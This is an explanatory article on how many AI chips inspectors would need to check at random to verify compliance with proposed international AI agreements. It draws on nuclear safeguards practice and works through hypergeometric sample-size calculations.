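# Sample sizes for random physical inspection of AI accelerators

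## What inspectors look for and why they check only some chips

Inspectors use random physical inspection to check that the owner of many AI chips still has them, has not altered them, and runs the software that an agreement requires. They examine a random selection of chips from a declared list, then use probability theory to work out what they can infer about the rest if they find no problems. The method is modeled on nuclear safeguards, under which officials of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit reactors and fuel stores to verify declared amounts of nuclear material.

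Random physical inspection of AI chips is still mostly a proposal. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes on-site checks as an established tool of American export control. But international agreements that would rely on such checks were still at the stage of concepts and early negotiation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

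### The hardware and the rules

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, built for training and running large AI models. It differs from a gaming card mainly in how fast it can exchange data with other chips. Developers need that speed because the largest models do not fit in one chip's memory and must be spread over many chips working in step. Several chips sit in a server, which is a computer with its own ordinary processor, storage and network connections. Servers slide into racks, which are cabinets that may hold dozens of chips each, and a data centre holds rows of racks.

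Firmware is low-level software stored on the device itself. The chipmaker usually writes it, and users find it much harder to replace than the programs they install, so *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) recommends putting any function that reports on a chip's use there. The paper cites a commercial precedent from Nvidia, which once sold graphics cards whose firmware and drivers could detect when the owner was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

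Treaty drafters focus on chips because they are expensive, specialised and countable. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. Governments can't see how many operations a run uses from outside a building, but they can find the chips, keep them in monitored facilities, and check what they are doing. The draft therefore forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

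Locating the chips does not show what they are used for, because harmless and forbidden training use the same hardware. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that the chips' firmware keep a log. At random moments, the firmware would copy the piece of the model then in the chip's memory and store a hash of it, a short fingerprint that in practice only that exact data could produce. The owner would later have to show inspectors the training run that each fingerprint came from.

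This kind of agreement needs a chip register, which lists the serial number, owner and location of every declared chip. It also needs each chip to keep its required features.

### Three ways to break the rules

A registered chip can be in violation because it is missing, because someone has altered its hardware, or because it is not running the required firmware. Finding one such chip proves something different in each case.

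Diversion means that a chip is no longer where the register lists it. If the owner cannot produce the chip, the register entry is wrong, and the chip may be in use somewhere inspectors cannot see. Its absence doesn't show where it went or what it is doing. It may have failed and been scrapped without anyone updating the register.

Tampering means physically altering a chip, for example by opening its package to read out a secret key or to bypass the circuit that enforces approved firmware. Innocent explanations for this are harder to find. An altered chip's logs cannot be trusted, but the alteration does not prove that a forbidden training run took place.

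A chip with intact hardware may still have disabled firmware, meaning that its logging has been off or that it has been running a version the agreement does not allow. Inspectors then know that some of the chip's activity is unaccounted for. The owner might have missed an update. Shavit warns that an owner could also run an old version without logging and install the required one shortly before the inspectors arrive, so he wants chips to confirm the update remotely at an earlier date.

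In Shavit's scheme, the strongest evidence of a violation would come from a chip that passes all these tests. If its log holds a fingerprint from a forbidden run, that can expose the whole run, provided that inspectors can reliably test the owner's account of where the fingerprint came from. No method for doing so existed when Shavit wrote, and he lists it as an open problem. The owner of a forbidden run must therefore either leave the evidence on the chips or hide it by diverting chips, tampering with them or disabling their firmware, which the physical check is meant to make risky.

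### Why a chip's own report may not be enough

Checking chips remotely would be far cheaper than inspecting them in person. Many chips already support remote attestation, in which the chip uses a secret key placed inside it by the manufacturer to sign a statement about the firmware it is running, and a distant computer verifies the signature. The same key can support a location check, in which trusted servers time how long the chip takes to respond. Avellar and Grunewald would use such timing as the first means of detection for exported chips and keep on-site visits for high-risk cases.

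That order seems sensible against a smuggler. A rival state is a harder opponent because it owns the building, can work on the chip for as long as it likes, and can hire very good engineers. If those engineers extract the key, another device can sign statements as if it were the chip. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume an adversary willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion, and judge that existing chips are probably not secure against it. They estimate that chips with better protection would take at least two more years.

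The record of such protections partly supports that pessimism. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that held a high security certification (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this general kind. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. In April 2026, Ansari described the gap between commercial attestation and a version that could resist a state with physical access as substantial but narrowing.

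Physical inspection allows a chip to be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof. An attack on a tamper-evident chip may succeed, but it leaves marks, which are useful only if someone inspects the chip. Shavit expects most hardware attacks to cause damage that an owner would struggle to hide from a later examination. Baker and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the feature that restricts a chip to approved system software. They require it to be at least tamper-evident, with random inspections unless it is also tamper-proof. A backdoor that a chipmaker builds in at the factory need not leave any sign of later interference, so inspectors who distrust the manufacturer also have to examine designs and production.

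### Baker's inspections, and what surrounds them

An appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) contains the most explicit plan for inspection visits, adapting nuclear practice to a hypothetical chip agreement. Its names for the inspections are new, but the methods have nuclear counterparts.

In a *diversion detection inspection*, inspectors pick a random sample of the serial numbers a facility has declared, the operator gives them access to those chips, and they confirm that each one is there. An operator could claim that a missing chip was shipped out that morning, so Baker proposes requiring facilities to hold each chip for a minimum period after receiving it.

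A *tampering detection inspection* starts with the same kind of draw, but inspectors examine the selected chips for alterations. Because getting to the chip is the expensive part, Baker suggests combining the tampering check with other inspections. Inspectors can also check the firmware and its logs on the same visit, and Shavit's version of a chip inspection includes both.

In the *undeclared item inspection*, inspectors start from the chips instead of the register. They count the chips in the server rooms, read the serial numbers of some, and compare those with the register. They also search areas that supposedly contain no chips, and watch the exits so that staff cannot wheel a rack out of one room while the inspectors are in another. This is the only one of Baker's data-centre inspections that could find a chip missing from the register, and it works only in buildings that inspectors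 already know about.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features on the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Physical inspection supports several of these layers but is not a layer itself. Inspectors would examine a random sample of the tamper-evident enclosures around monitoring devices, and would confirm the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction. Baker and colleagues list inspections to find hidden clusters only as a supplementary measure, since inspectors may never visit a well-concealed site.

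Scher and Thiergart give inspection a larger role. They propose two ways to locate chips. One uses secure on-chip mechanisms that do not exist yet. The other combines a register with physical checks on a random sample, which governments could start at once if they had the political will. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues likewise gives inspectors ongoing physical access at first, while its members develop tamper-resistant mechanisms that would reduce the number of visits. The disagreement is mostly about timing. Until hardware can resist tampering by a hostile owner, inspectors have to check chips in person, and the practical question is how many they must check.

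### Why a sample can do the work

There are too many chips to inspect them all. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023. Shavit supposes that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips a year, checking each of those GPUs annually would take about 4,000 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

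Inspectors do not need to find every violating chip, because finding one is enough to start an investigation. A serious violation involves many chips, since large training runs need many.

Suppose that a register lists 20 chips and that the owner has secretly sold two. Inspectors draw five serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. The chance that the first chip is present is 18 in 20. If it is, 19 chips remain in the draw, of which 17 are present, so the chance for the second is 17 in 19. Carrying on in this way, the chance that all five are present is

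18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18 × 15/17 × 14/16 ≈ 0.55.

The inspectors have a 45% chance of discovering the violation, assuming they never mistake a violating chip for a good one.

Four symbols describe the case:

- *N* is the installed base, the number of chips on the register from which inspectors draw: here 20.
- *D* is the goal number, the smallest number of violating chips that the inspection is designed to catch: here 2.
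- *n* is the sample size, the number of chips selected for checking: here 5.
- *β* (beta) is the chance of finding no violating chip when *D* of them exist: here 0.55. The detection probability is 1 − *β*, or 0.45.

The goal number is a minimum, and larger frauds are easier to detect. If the owner had sold four chips, the same five checks would have exposed the fraud about 72% of the time. In this example, a clean sample is poor evidence that no chips are missing, because five checks would probably find nothing wrong even if two were gone. To have more than a 90% chance of detecting two missing chips, inspectors would have to check 14 of the 20.

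Random sampling saves much more work at larger scale. If a register lists 20,000 chips and 2,000 are in violation, the same tenth as before, 22 random checks give a detection probability of 90%. If only two of the 20,000 are in violation, inspectors need to check about 13,700 for the same probability. The share of chips in violation matters most, which is why Baker recommends random sampling where the violating items are numerous and the compliant ones do not vastly outnumber them.

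All of this depends on the owner not knowing which chips the inspectors will pick. Shavit assumes an owner who will break the rules only if they can still appear compliant. Such an owner might accept a 45% risk of exposure for a large enough gain, but would probably be much more hesitant at 90%.

### Chips that were never on the register

The calculation covers only the chips on the list. Suppose the owner in the small example has all 20 declared chips in perfect order and another six undeclared chips in a warehouse. Even if inspectors check all 20 declared chips every week for a year, they have no chance of drawing one of the six. Avellar and Grunewald make the same point about export checks, where inspectors can confirm that the right chips are present only if they have a record of which chips should be there.

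Nuclear history suggests that states that cheat avoid the sites inspectors check. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. States built secret facilities instead, and the early inspection system, designed around declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect them. The IAEA investigated such facilities in four countries. In three of those countries (Syria, North Korea and Iran), it learned of the facilities mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies.

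Hidden chips may be even harder to find. Scher and Thiergart point out that they look like any other computers from a distance, and that a secret data centre may be too easy to conceal for searches to be the main safeguard. They would rather track chips from the factory onward, because few plants can make them. This works better for new chips than for old ones. Shavit noted in 2023 that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and that some might be impossible for any government to locate.

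Inspecting a sample of the declared chips is useful even if the owner has hidden others. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a plausible plan in which a violator does the forbidden research on a small hidden cluster, then runs the large-scale training on monitored machines because they have most of the computing power. Inspections could catch that training run, but not one small enough to be done entirely on the hidden chips.

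## Choosing the smallest violation to catch and the confidence required

Inspectors have to choose the goal number *D* and the detection probability before they can calculate a sample size. Suppose a register lists one million chips. For a 90% chance of catching an owner with 10,000 chips in violation, inspectors need to check 230. For a 50% chance, they need to check only 69. But for a 90% chance of catching an owner with just 14 chips in violation, they need to check about 152,000.

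The goal number depends on how much harm a given number of chips could do, and the detection probability depends on how high the risk of being caught must be to deter the owner. Neither can be derived from statistics. Nuclear inspectors have used explicit numbers for both since the 1970s.

### How nuclear inspectors set the goal

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a *significant quantity* as roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough for one nuclear explosive. The amount is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium, which a bomb-maker would have to enrich further. These amounts allow for losses in manufacturing, so they are not critical masses.

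Inspectors calculate *D*, the number of items a state would have to empty to collect a significant quantity, by dividing that quantity by the average amount in each item and rounding up. If a store holds plutonium in cans of 1.5 kg, a state would have to empty six cans to collect 8 kg, so *D* is 6. If the cans hold 100 g each, *D* is 80. The IAEA then sets the sample size according to the chance that the sample will include at least one defective item if *D* items are defective, as Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*.

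A state could also remove only half the plutonium from each can, but it would then have to open 11 cans instead of six. Inspectors would be more likely to pick one of those cans but less likely to notice that plutonium was missing from it. Similarly, the owner of AI chips could use each chip for forbidden work only half the time. That would double the number of chips involved and leave less evidence on each.

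The nuclear numbers began as rough judgements. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. There are no agreed equivalents for AI. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they set their proposed ban at 10^24 operations partly out of caution.

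### From a forbidden run to a number of chips

Once an agreement names a forbidden amount of training, the conversion to chips is simple. Let *H* be the number of operations in the forbidden run, *a* the number that one chip performs in a day, and *T* the length of the run in days. Each chip contributes *aT* operations, so Shavit calculates that the owner needs at least

*D* = *H* / (*aT*) chips.

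A run of 10^26 operations is a reasonable test case. Anthropic has stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than that, including training after the main run, according to the LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The research group Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

For the hardware, take Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips that each perform up to 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data. If they achieve half their rated speed, each performs

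2.25 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 86,400 ≈ 9.7 × 10^19 operations a day.

A run of 10^26 operations that lasts 100 days therefore needs about 10,300 chips. The table gives the number of chips needed for other runs, assuming every chip runs at half its rated 16-bit speed.

| Operations in the run | H100s for 100 days | GB200 chips for 100 days | GB200 chips for 740 days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10^24 | 234 | 103 | 14 |
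| 10^25 | 2,339 | 1,029 | 140 |
| 10^26 | 23,382 | 10,289 | 1,391 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 116,910 | 51,441 | 6,952 |

Half speed is realistic for 16-bit training, but it may not be cautious enough. If inspectors underestimate what a chip can do, they set *D* too high and check too few chips. Shavit assumes that every chip runs continuously at its full 16-bit speed. A chip could match that rate with 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast, while running at only half its 8-bit speed. If the newer chips also double their speed at 8-bit, the goal number for the 100-day run of 10^26 operations falls to about 5,100.

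When the evidence is a log of what the chip trained, a fingerprint saved before a run passes the limit does not prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped there. Shavit therefore promises to catch only runs of at least twice the limit (2*H*), in which the second half leaves incriminating fingerprints. An agreement meant to catch runs at the limit itself can use half the limit in the calculation.

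### Why the goal number falls over time

Chip speed affects *D* most directly. Moving from the H100 to the GB200 cuts *D* by more than half, so a goal number written into a treaty as a fixed count of chips would soon be out of date.

Better training methods also matter if the agreement is meant to prevent a certain capability. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses an estimate that the efficiency of the main training stage triples each year. At that rate, a developer could match this year's run of 10^26 operations with a third as many next year. To keep catching models of the same capability, inspectors would have to lower the goal from 10,300 chips to about 3,400 after one year and 1,100 after two. If the agreement leaves *H* fixed, *D* stays higher, but the models developers can train within the rules keep getting better. The Claude figures make this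 pressing, since some models at or below 10^26 operations advanced the frontier. backslashN regards the figures as bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on monitoring computation.

The length of the run is harder to estimate. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, according to Epoch AI. But if a run takes too long, a rival can start later with better chips, better methods and more money, and still finish first. Rahman puts the limit on run length at one divided by the sum of the yearly growth rates of all three, or about 4.5 months at today's rates.

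An agreement that slows AI progress removes much of this pressure to hurry. Rahman assumes that under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, chips would improve by 6% a year and methods by 50%, while spending would grow by 3%. The limit then rises to 740 days. For a run of 10^26 operations on GB200 chips, *D* drops from about 7,500 to 1,400. An agreement that slows progress more therefore lets a patient violator use fewer chips. If inspectors return regularly, the longer run exposes each chip to more inspections, which partly offsets the drop in *D*.

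### A number of chips or a percentage

Inspectors can also state the goal as a share of the items on the list. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Material Control and Accountability* (2023) takes this approach for the department's nuclear sites. Staff normally check every item in an inventory, but a site may get approval to check a sample instead. The sample must give 95% confidence of detecting a defect rate of 3% for Category I material, 5% for Category II, and 10% for Categories III and IV. The category depends on how useful the material would be in a weapon and how much of it there is. For example, plutonium metal is in Category I at 2 kg or more and in Category IV below 200 g.

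Setting the smallest violation to catch as a percentage of the list keeps the sample small however long the list gets. Wendelberger calculated sample sizes for Los Alamos National Laboratory in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* (2015). If there are 100 Category I items, staff must check 63 of them. For lists of 15,000 to ten million items, the sample stays at 99 for Category I, 59 for Category II and 29 for the others.

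Ninety-nine checks is a small number for a list of ten million items, but the size of the violation they can miss grows with the list. On a register of four million H100s, 3% is 120,000 chips, enough to repeat a training run of Grok 4's size in about 100 days. An owner could divert just 12,000 chips and still train a very large model, and 99 checks would probably miss the diversion.

The Department of Energy can accept percentages because sampling is only one of its protections. Guards search people and vehicles leaving the most sensitive areas, seals reveal whether someone has opened a container, and staff repeat the inventory every two months where they process Category I material. At Los Alamos, as Wendelberger describes, staff confirm everywhere except in one vault that every item is present, and they use the random sample to choose which unsealed items to measure. Foreign inspectors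 at a data centre would have much less control over the building.

For a forbidden training run, it makes more sense to define the smallest violation as a number of chips than as a percentage. The run needs the same 10,300 chips whether the owner has 50,000 or five million. Those chips are about 21% of the smaller register but only 0.2% of the larger one, so the larger one requires a bigger sample. A percentage is better for judging how well an owner keeps records, for instance whether more than 3% of the locations on the register are wrong. It would also suit an agreement meant to preserve a balance between two countries' total computing power, where losing track of 1% matters in proportion to the total.

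Inspectors who choose the smallest violation to catch must also decide whose chips it covers. If they apply a threshold of 10,300 chips to each company separately, they can ignore a company with only 5,000. But a government could order ten such companies to contribute to the same run. Shavit proposes treating all the owners as one and sampling from their combined stock. This takes more checks, and he thinks it is probably practical only for the largest runs.

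### What 50%, 90% and 95% buy

The IAEA commonly plans for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, which it calls low, medium and high. Shavit uses 90% for chips, and the Department of Energy requires 95%. In the register of one million chips with 10,000 in violation, a 50% chance of detection takes 69 checks, 90% takes 230 and 95% takes 299. Raising the probability from 50% to 90% more than triples the number of checks, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds only 30% and halves the owner's chance of escaping detection. The second increase is worthwhile if the inspector can afford checks on this scale at all.

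For the owner, these detection levels differ more than the percentages suggest. Suppose the owner weighs only the gain from an undetected violation against the loss from getting caught. At 50% detection, cheating is worthwhile if the gain is larger than the loss. At 90%, the gain must be more than nine times the loss, and at 95%, more than 19 times. Governments are not this calculating, and the loss may be small if other countries are reluctant to punish a violation. The IAEA considers deterrence essentially impossible to quantify, though it expects better detection to deter more.

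Inspectors may still catch an owner who stays below the goal number. If they plan for a 90% chance of catching a violation of 10,000 chips, they have about a 68% chance of catching one of 5,000 and about a 99% chance of catching one of 20,000. If they plan for a 50% chance, the figures are about 29% and 75%. A low detection probability is therefore easier to defend when inspectors expect any serious violation to be well above *D*, or when they will return several times before the run is over.

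A 90% detection probability is the chance that the sample would expose an owner with *D* violating chips. How certain inspectors can be that an owner is honest after a clean sample is a different figure, because it also depends on what they believed beforehand. If they thought there was a 10% chance that the owner had *D* violating chips, and otherwise none, a clean sample reduces that chance to about 1%. If they started at 50%, it falls to about 9%. Inspectors therefore have reason to demand more checks from an owner they already suspect. These figures assume that inspectors recognise every violating chip they pick.

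### Different violations, different goals

The calculation so far treats a chip with disabled firmware the same as a missing chip, but owners can get very different amounts of forbidden work out of the two.

An owner who disables the firmware has to keep the chip where the register lists it, and may have to restore the firmware before the next check. Suppose chips must confirm their firmware remotely every 30 days and the owner cannot fake the confirmation. A run of 10^26 operations would then have to finish between two confirmations, which would take about 34,300 GB200 chips. Inspectors could set a high goal number for this violation and examine relatively few chips. If the owner can fake the confirmation, a high goal number is no longer safe.

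A physically altered chip may produce false logs for the rest of its life, so the cautious choice for *T* is the longest run that an owner would plausibly attempt. If *T* is 740 days, *D* is about 1,400. Inspectors would like to catch even one altered chip, since it may show that the owner has a working attack and is preparing to use it more widely. Random sampling is poorly suited to this, because the chance of picking one particular chip from a register of a million is tiny.

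Diversion calls for the lowest goal number because missing chips can work undisturbed for years and accumulate. The IAEA uses the term *protracted diversion* for a state removing small amounts that together reach a significant quantity within one accounting period, but chips last longer than a typical accounting period. An owner who diverts 300 a year has 1,500 after five years, enough for the 740-day run, so inspectors need to count all missing chips together instead of starting from zero each year. They also need to count chips that were never on the register. If intelligence agencies suspect that a country has 1,000 hidden GB200s, it needs only about 400 more.

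Some rules would require inspectors to catch even smaller violations. Eight GB200 chips would exceed the 16-H100 limit on unmonitored clusters in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Inspectors would have to check a quarter of a register of one million chips to have a 90% chance of noticing that eight were missing, so random sampling cannot realistically enforce this limit.

Diversion is also the easiest violation to check for. Confirming a serial number takes much less work than examining a chip for alterations, so inspectors can confirm that a large sample of chips is present and examine only some of them more closely.

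### Do small, scattered clusters lower the goal?

A few missing chips seem less harmless than they once did, because newer methods of training large models rely less on fast connections between chips in the same building. In the DiLoCo family of methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and the sites then exchange and average their changes. Rahman calculates that large runs could work over ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits a second, thousands of times slower than those inside a data centre.

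One simulation modeled a developer who keeps every site within the 16-H100 limit and trains for up to 740 days. To reach 10^24 operations, the developer would need two sites with a total of 32 H100s, at a hardware cost of $1.6 million. Reaching 10^25 would take 34 sites and 544 chips of similar speed, at $31 million, and reaching 10^26 would take 4,706 sites and about 75,000 H100s, at $3.8 billion.

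These numbers are higher than the goal numbers for a single cluster. Running at half their 8-bit speed for 740 days, about 160 H100s in one place could perform 10^25 operations and about 1,600 could perform 10^26. Scattering the chips multiplies the number required by more than three for 10^25 operations and by almost 50 for 10^26. Scattered chips are less efficient because the copies of the model diverge between exchanges and, at the largest scale, because slow connections delay training. The small sites also limit the size of the model, so Rahman estimates that the scattered run of 10^26 operations would produce a model only as good as one from an efficient run of about 2 × 10^25.

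So distributed training does not lower *D* below Shavit's formula, which already assumes that the chips cooperate without loss. Nor does it justify a higher number, because a violator does not have to scatter the chips to hide them. If the newer chips also double their speed in 8-bit arithmetic, about 700 of them could complete the run of 10^26 in 740 days, and they would fill only ten racks.

The goal number has to apply to all the sites combined, because an owner can take 16 chips from each of 34 data centres and use them without bringing them together. If inspectors set a separate goal of 100 chips for each data centre, every site could pass while the owner takes enough chips in total for a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

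The evidence for the largest scattered runs is thin. The biggest published run with these methods, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, and Rahman's estimates of the efficiency losses rest mostly on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. He also assumes that the developer has enough training data and is willing to wait two years, although he finds that six months would be enough to exceed the legal thresholds he considers. The result for 10^24 operations needs the least extrapolation and is the most troublesome for inspectors. At that threshold *D* can be as low as 14, which gives the figure of 152,000 checks. Rahman's countermeasures rely mainly on tracking chips, limiting the memory as well as the speed of unregistered clusters, and encouraging whistleblowers.

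## Calculating the sample for one inspection

Inspectors can calculate how many chips to check (*n*) from the number of chips on the register (*N*), the smallest violation they want to catch (*D*) and the acceptable risk of missing it (*β*). The simplest calculation covers a single visit and assumes that inspectors are equally likely to pick any chip on the register, recognise every violating chip they pick, and count one violating chip as a detection. Fakes, overlooked alterations, tolerated failures and sampling by group complicate the calculation but don't change its core.

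### The chance of missing every violating chip

In the example with 20 chips, the chance of a miss was a product of five fractions, one for each chip drawn. Each compliant chip that left the draw took one from the top and one from the bottom of the next fraction. The same reasoning works for any register. The first fraction is (*N* − *D*)/*N*, the share of chips that comply, and the chance that all *n* chips comply is

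(*N* − *D*)/*N* × (*N* − *D* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *D* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1).

A shorter way to write the same number is

C(*N* − *D*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of different sets of *b* items that one can choose from *a* items. The bottom counts every sample the inspectors might draw, and the top counts the samples that contain no violating chip. In the example there are 15,504 possible samples of five, and 8,568 of them include neither missing chip, which gives the same 0.55. Statisticians call the full set of probabilities, for finding none, one, two or more violating chips, the hypergeometric distribution.

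The same probability can be worked out from the violating chips' side. Suppose the inspectors have already chosen their five chips, and the two missing ones are scattered at random over the register. The first falls outside the sample with a chance of 15/20. That leaves 14 places outside the sample among the remaining 19, so the second falls outside with a chance of 14/19. The product is again 0.55, and it took two fractions instead of five. In general there are *D* fractions:

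(*N* − *n*)/*N* × (*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *n* − *D* + 1)/(*N* − *D* + 1).

This form saves a lot of arithmetic when a large sample is meant to catch a handful of chips.

If inspectors check more chips than there are compliant ones, their sample must include at least one noncompliant chip. The sample therefore never needs to be larger than *N* − *D* + 1 (IAEA, 1982).

### Finding the smallest sample that is large enough

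The exact formula has no simple solution for *n*, so inspectors have to search for it. Each additional check lowers the chance of a miss, so they can start at *n* = 0 and raise *n* until that chance is no higher than *β*.

*Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability* (Darby, 2010) shows such a search for 100 items, five of them defective, with a required detection probability of 90%. Darby was calculating how many nuclear weapons Sandia National Laboratories should test from a small stockpile. The chance of missing all five defective items is 0.95 after one check, 0.58 after ten and 0.101 after 36. The 37th check lowers it to 0.093, below the 0.10 allowed, so the sample size is 37.

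For a long register, a computer can find the sample size by halving the range of possible sizes at each step instead of counting upwards. This takes about 17 tries for 100,000 possibilities. The computer should add the logarithms of the fractions rather than calculate the two C terms, because C(100,000, 20,567) has about 22,000 digits.

Software that calculates the sample size is worth checking. Darby found that one of two methods in use at Sandia gave 32 items instead of 37 in the same example, because it in effect assumed six defective items rather than five. With 32 checks, the detection probability is only 86%. The discrepancy shrinks in large populations, but inspectors at a small site would have had less assurance than they believed.

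A goal stated as a percentage can give a fractional number of defects. For example, 3% of 78 items is 2.34. If staff enter 2.34 into software that accepts fractions, they get a sample of 56 for a 95% chance of detection. Wendelberger instead takes a weighted average of the chance of missing every defect when there are two and when there are three, and gets a sample of 58. A goal based on a training run avoids fractions because inspectors round *D* up to whole chips before they begin.

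### Two shortcuts

Two approximations do give *n* directly. Each replaces a product of slightly different fractions with a single fraction raised to a power.

The binomial shortcut starts from the chips that inspectors draw. It treats the chance of drawing a compliant chip as 1 − *D*/*N* every time, as if inspectors returned each chip to the draw and might pick it again. The chance of missing every violating chip is then (1 − *D*/*N*)^*n*. Setting this equal to *β* and taking logarithms of both sides gives

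*n* = ln *β* / ln(1 − *D*/*N*).

American food inspectors plan their sampling this way. *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities*, from the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), follows the same steps and lists 230 samples for a 90% chance of detecting a violation that affects 1% of products. The calculation does not use the population size, which is reasonable for a food supply far larger than any sample.

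Inspectors don't return checked chips to the draw, so each compliant chip they find slightly lowers the chance that the next one is also compliant. The true chance of missing every violating chip is therefore lower than the binomial figure. The binomial shortcut never gives too small a sample, but it gives a larger one than necessary, and the excess grows with the share of the register that inspectors sample.

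The IAEA's shortcut starts from the violating chips. It treats each of them as having the same chance, 1 − *n*/*N*, of falling outside the sample, whatever happens to the others. All *D* then escape with a chance of (1 − *n*/*N*)^*D*. Setting this equal to *β*, taking the *D*th root and solving for *n* gives

*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*D*)).

In both cases inspectors round the answer up to a whole number. The IAEA's version also gives more checks than needed. Each violating chip left out of the sample leaves one fewer place outside it for the next, so the true chance of a miss is again lower than the approximation. In this version, the excess depends on the share of registered chips in violation.

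The IAEA's formula is exact for a slightly different draw, in which each chip is selected independently with the same probability. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) offers auditors both this method and the usual fixed-size sample. The drawback of independent selection is that nobody knows in advance how many items will be selected. The paper's most lopsided comparison has 100 items, 50 of them bad, and a selection rate of 1%. Drawing exactly one item finds a bad one 50% of the time. Giving each item a 1% chance finds one only 39.5% of the time, largely because this method often selects nothing.

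Both shortcuts date from before inspectors used computers. An early report from the Sandia Corporation, *A Formula for Determining Sample Size in Hypergeometric Sampling*, contains long tables of the factor 1 − *β*^(1/*D*). Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022) report in *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection* that IAEA inspectors later did the sum on hand-held calculators. The IAEA uses its own formula for items that a state may have emptied, and a version of the binomial for items that the state may have only partly emptied.

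A rougher approximation is easier for mental arithmetic. When *D* and the sample are both small relative to *N*, the two formulas give a sample size of about 2.3 × *N*/*D* for 90% detection and 3 × *N*/*D* for 95%. Halving the goal number therefore roughly doubles the sample size.

### How far off the IAEA's formula can be

Krieger and Burr, two IAEA statisticians, examined whether the agency was wasting effort by using the approximation. They proved that, for any number of items, any goal number and any detection probability up to 95%, the approximation requires at most three more checks than the exact method, and never fewer.

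The proof uses the version of the exact formula that multiplies one fraction for each violating chip. The largest of these fractions is 1 − *n*/*N*, and the smallest is 1 − *n*/(*N* − *D* + 1), so the true chance of a miss lies between these two values, each raised to the power *D*. Solving for *n* at both ends gives two sample sizes that differ by (*D* − 1)(1 − *β*^(1/*D*)), which is always less than ln(1/*β*). That limit is 2.3 checks at 90% detection and just under 3.0 at 95%. Rounding up to whole chips can add a little, but the total excess never reaches four. The limit doesn't depend on the length of the register, so it applies equally to ten million chips and to a hundred cans.

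The formula is least accurate in unusual cases. If 95 of 100 items are defective, checking one item gives a 95% chance of detection, but the formula gives a sample size of four. If 150 of 377 items are defective, the exact sample size is six and the formula gives eight. Krieger and Burr leave it to users to decide whether the difference matters, and suggest the exact method where each sample is expensive.

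Lee and colleagues, who work for South Korea's nuclear safeguards agency, compared the IAEA's procedure with an exact calculation on past data from a fuel fabrication plant. They concluded, however, that the IAEA's approximations make the sample larger than necessary. This is compatible with Krieger and Burr's finding, because Krieger and Burr studied only the formula for emptied items. Lee and colleagues found the excess in the total and in the more precise measurements, for which the IAEA uses the binomial version.

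The IAEA's manual had already given a closer approximation in 1982, which replaces *N* with *N* − (*D* − 1)/2:

*n* = (1 − *β*^(1/*D*)) × (*N* − (*D* − 1)/2).

### The sample for a register of 100,000 chips

The table compares the three methods for a register of 100,000 chips, with every answer rounded up.

| Violating chips (*D*) | Exact, 90% | Binomial, 90% | IAEA, 90% | Exact, 95% | Binomial, 95% | IAEA, 95% |
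|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 229 | 230 | 230 | 298 | 299 | 300 |
| 100 | 2,276 | 2,302 | 2,277 | 2,950 | 2,995 | 2,952 |
| 10 | 20,567 | 23,025 | 20,568 | 25,886 | 29,956 | 25,887 |
| 1 | 90,000 | 230,258 | 90,000 | 95,000 | 299,572 | 95,000 |

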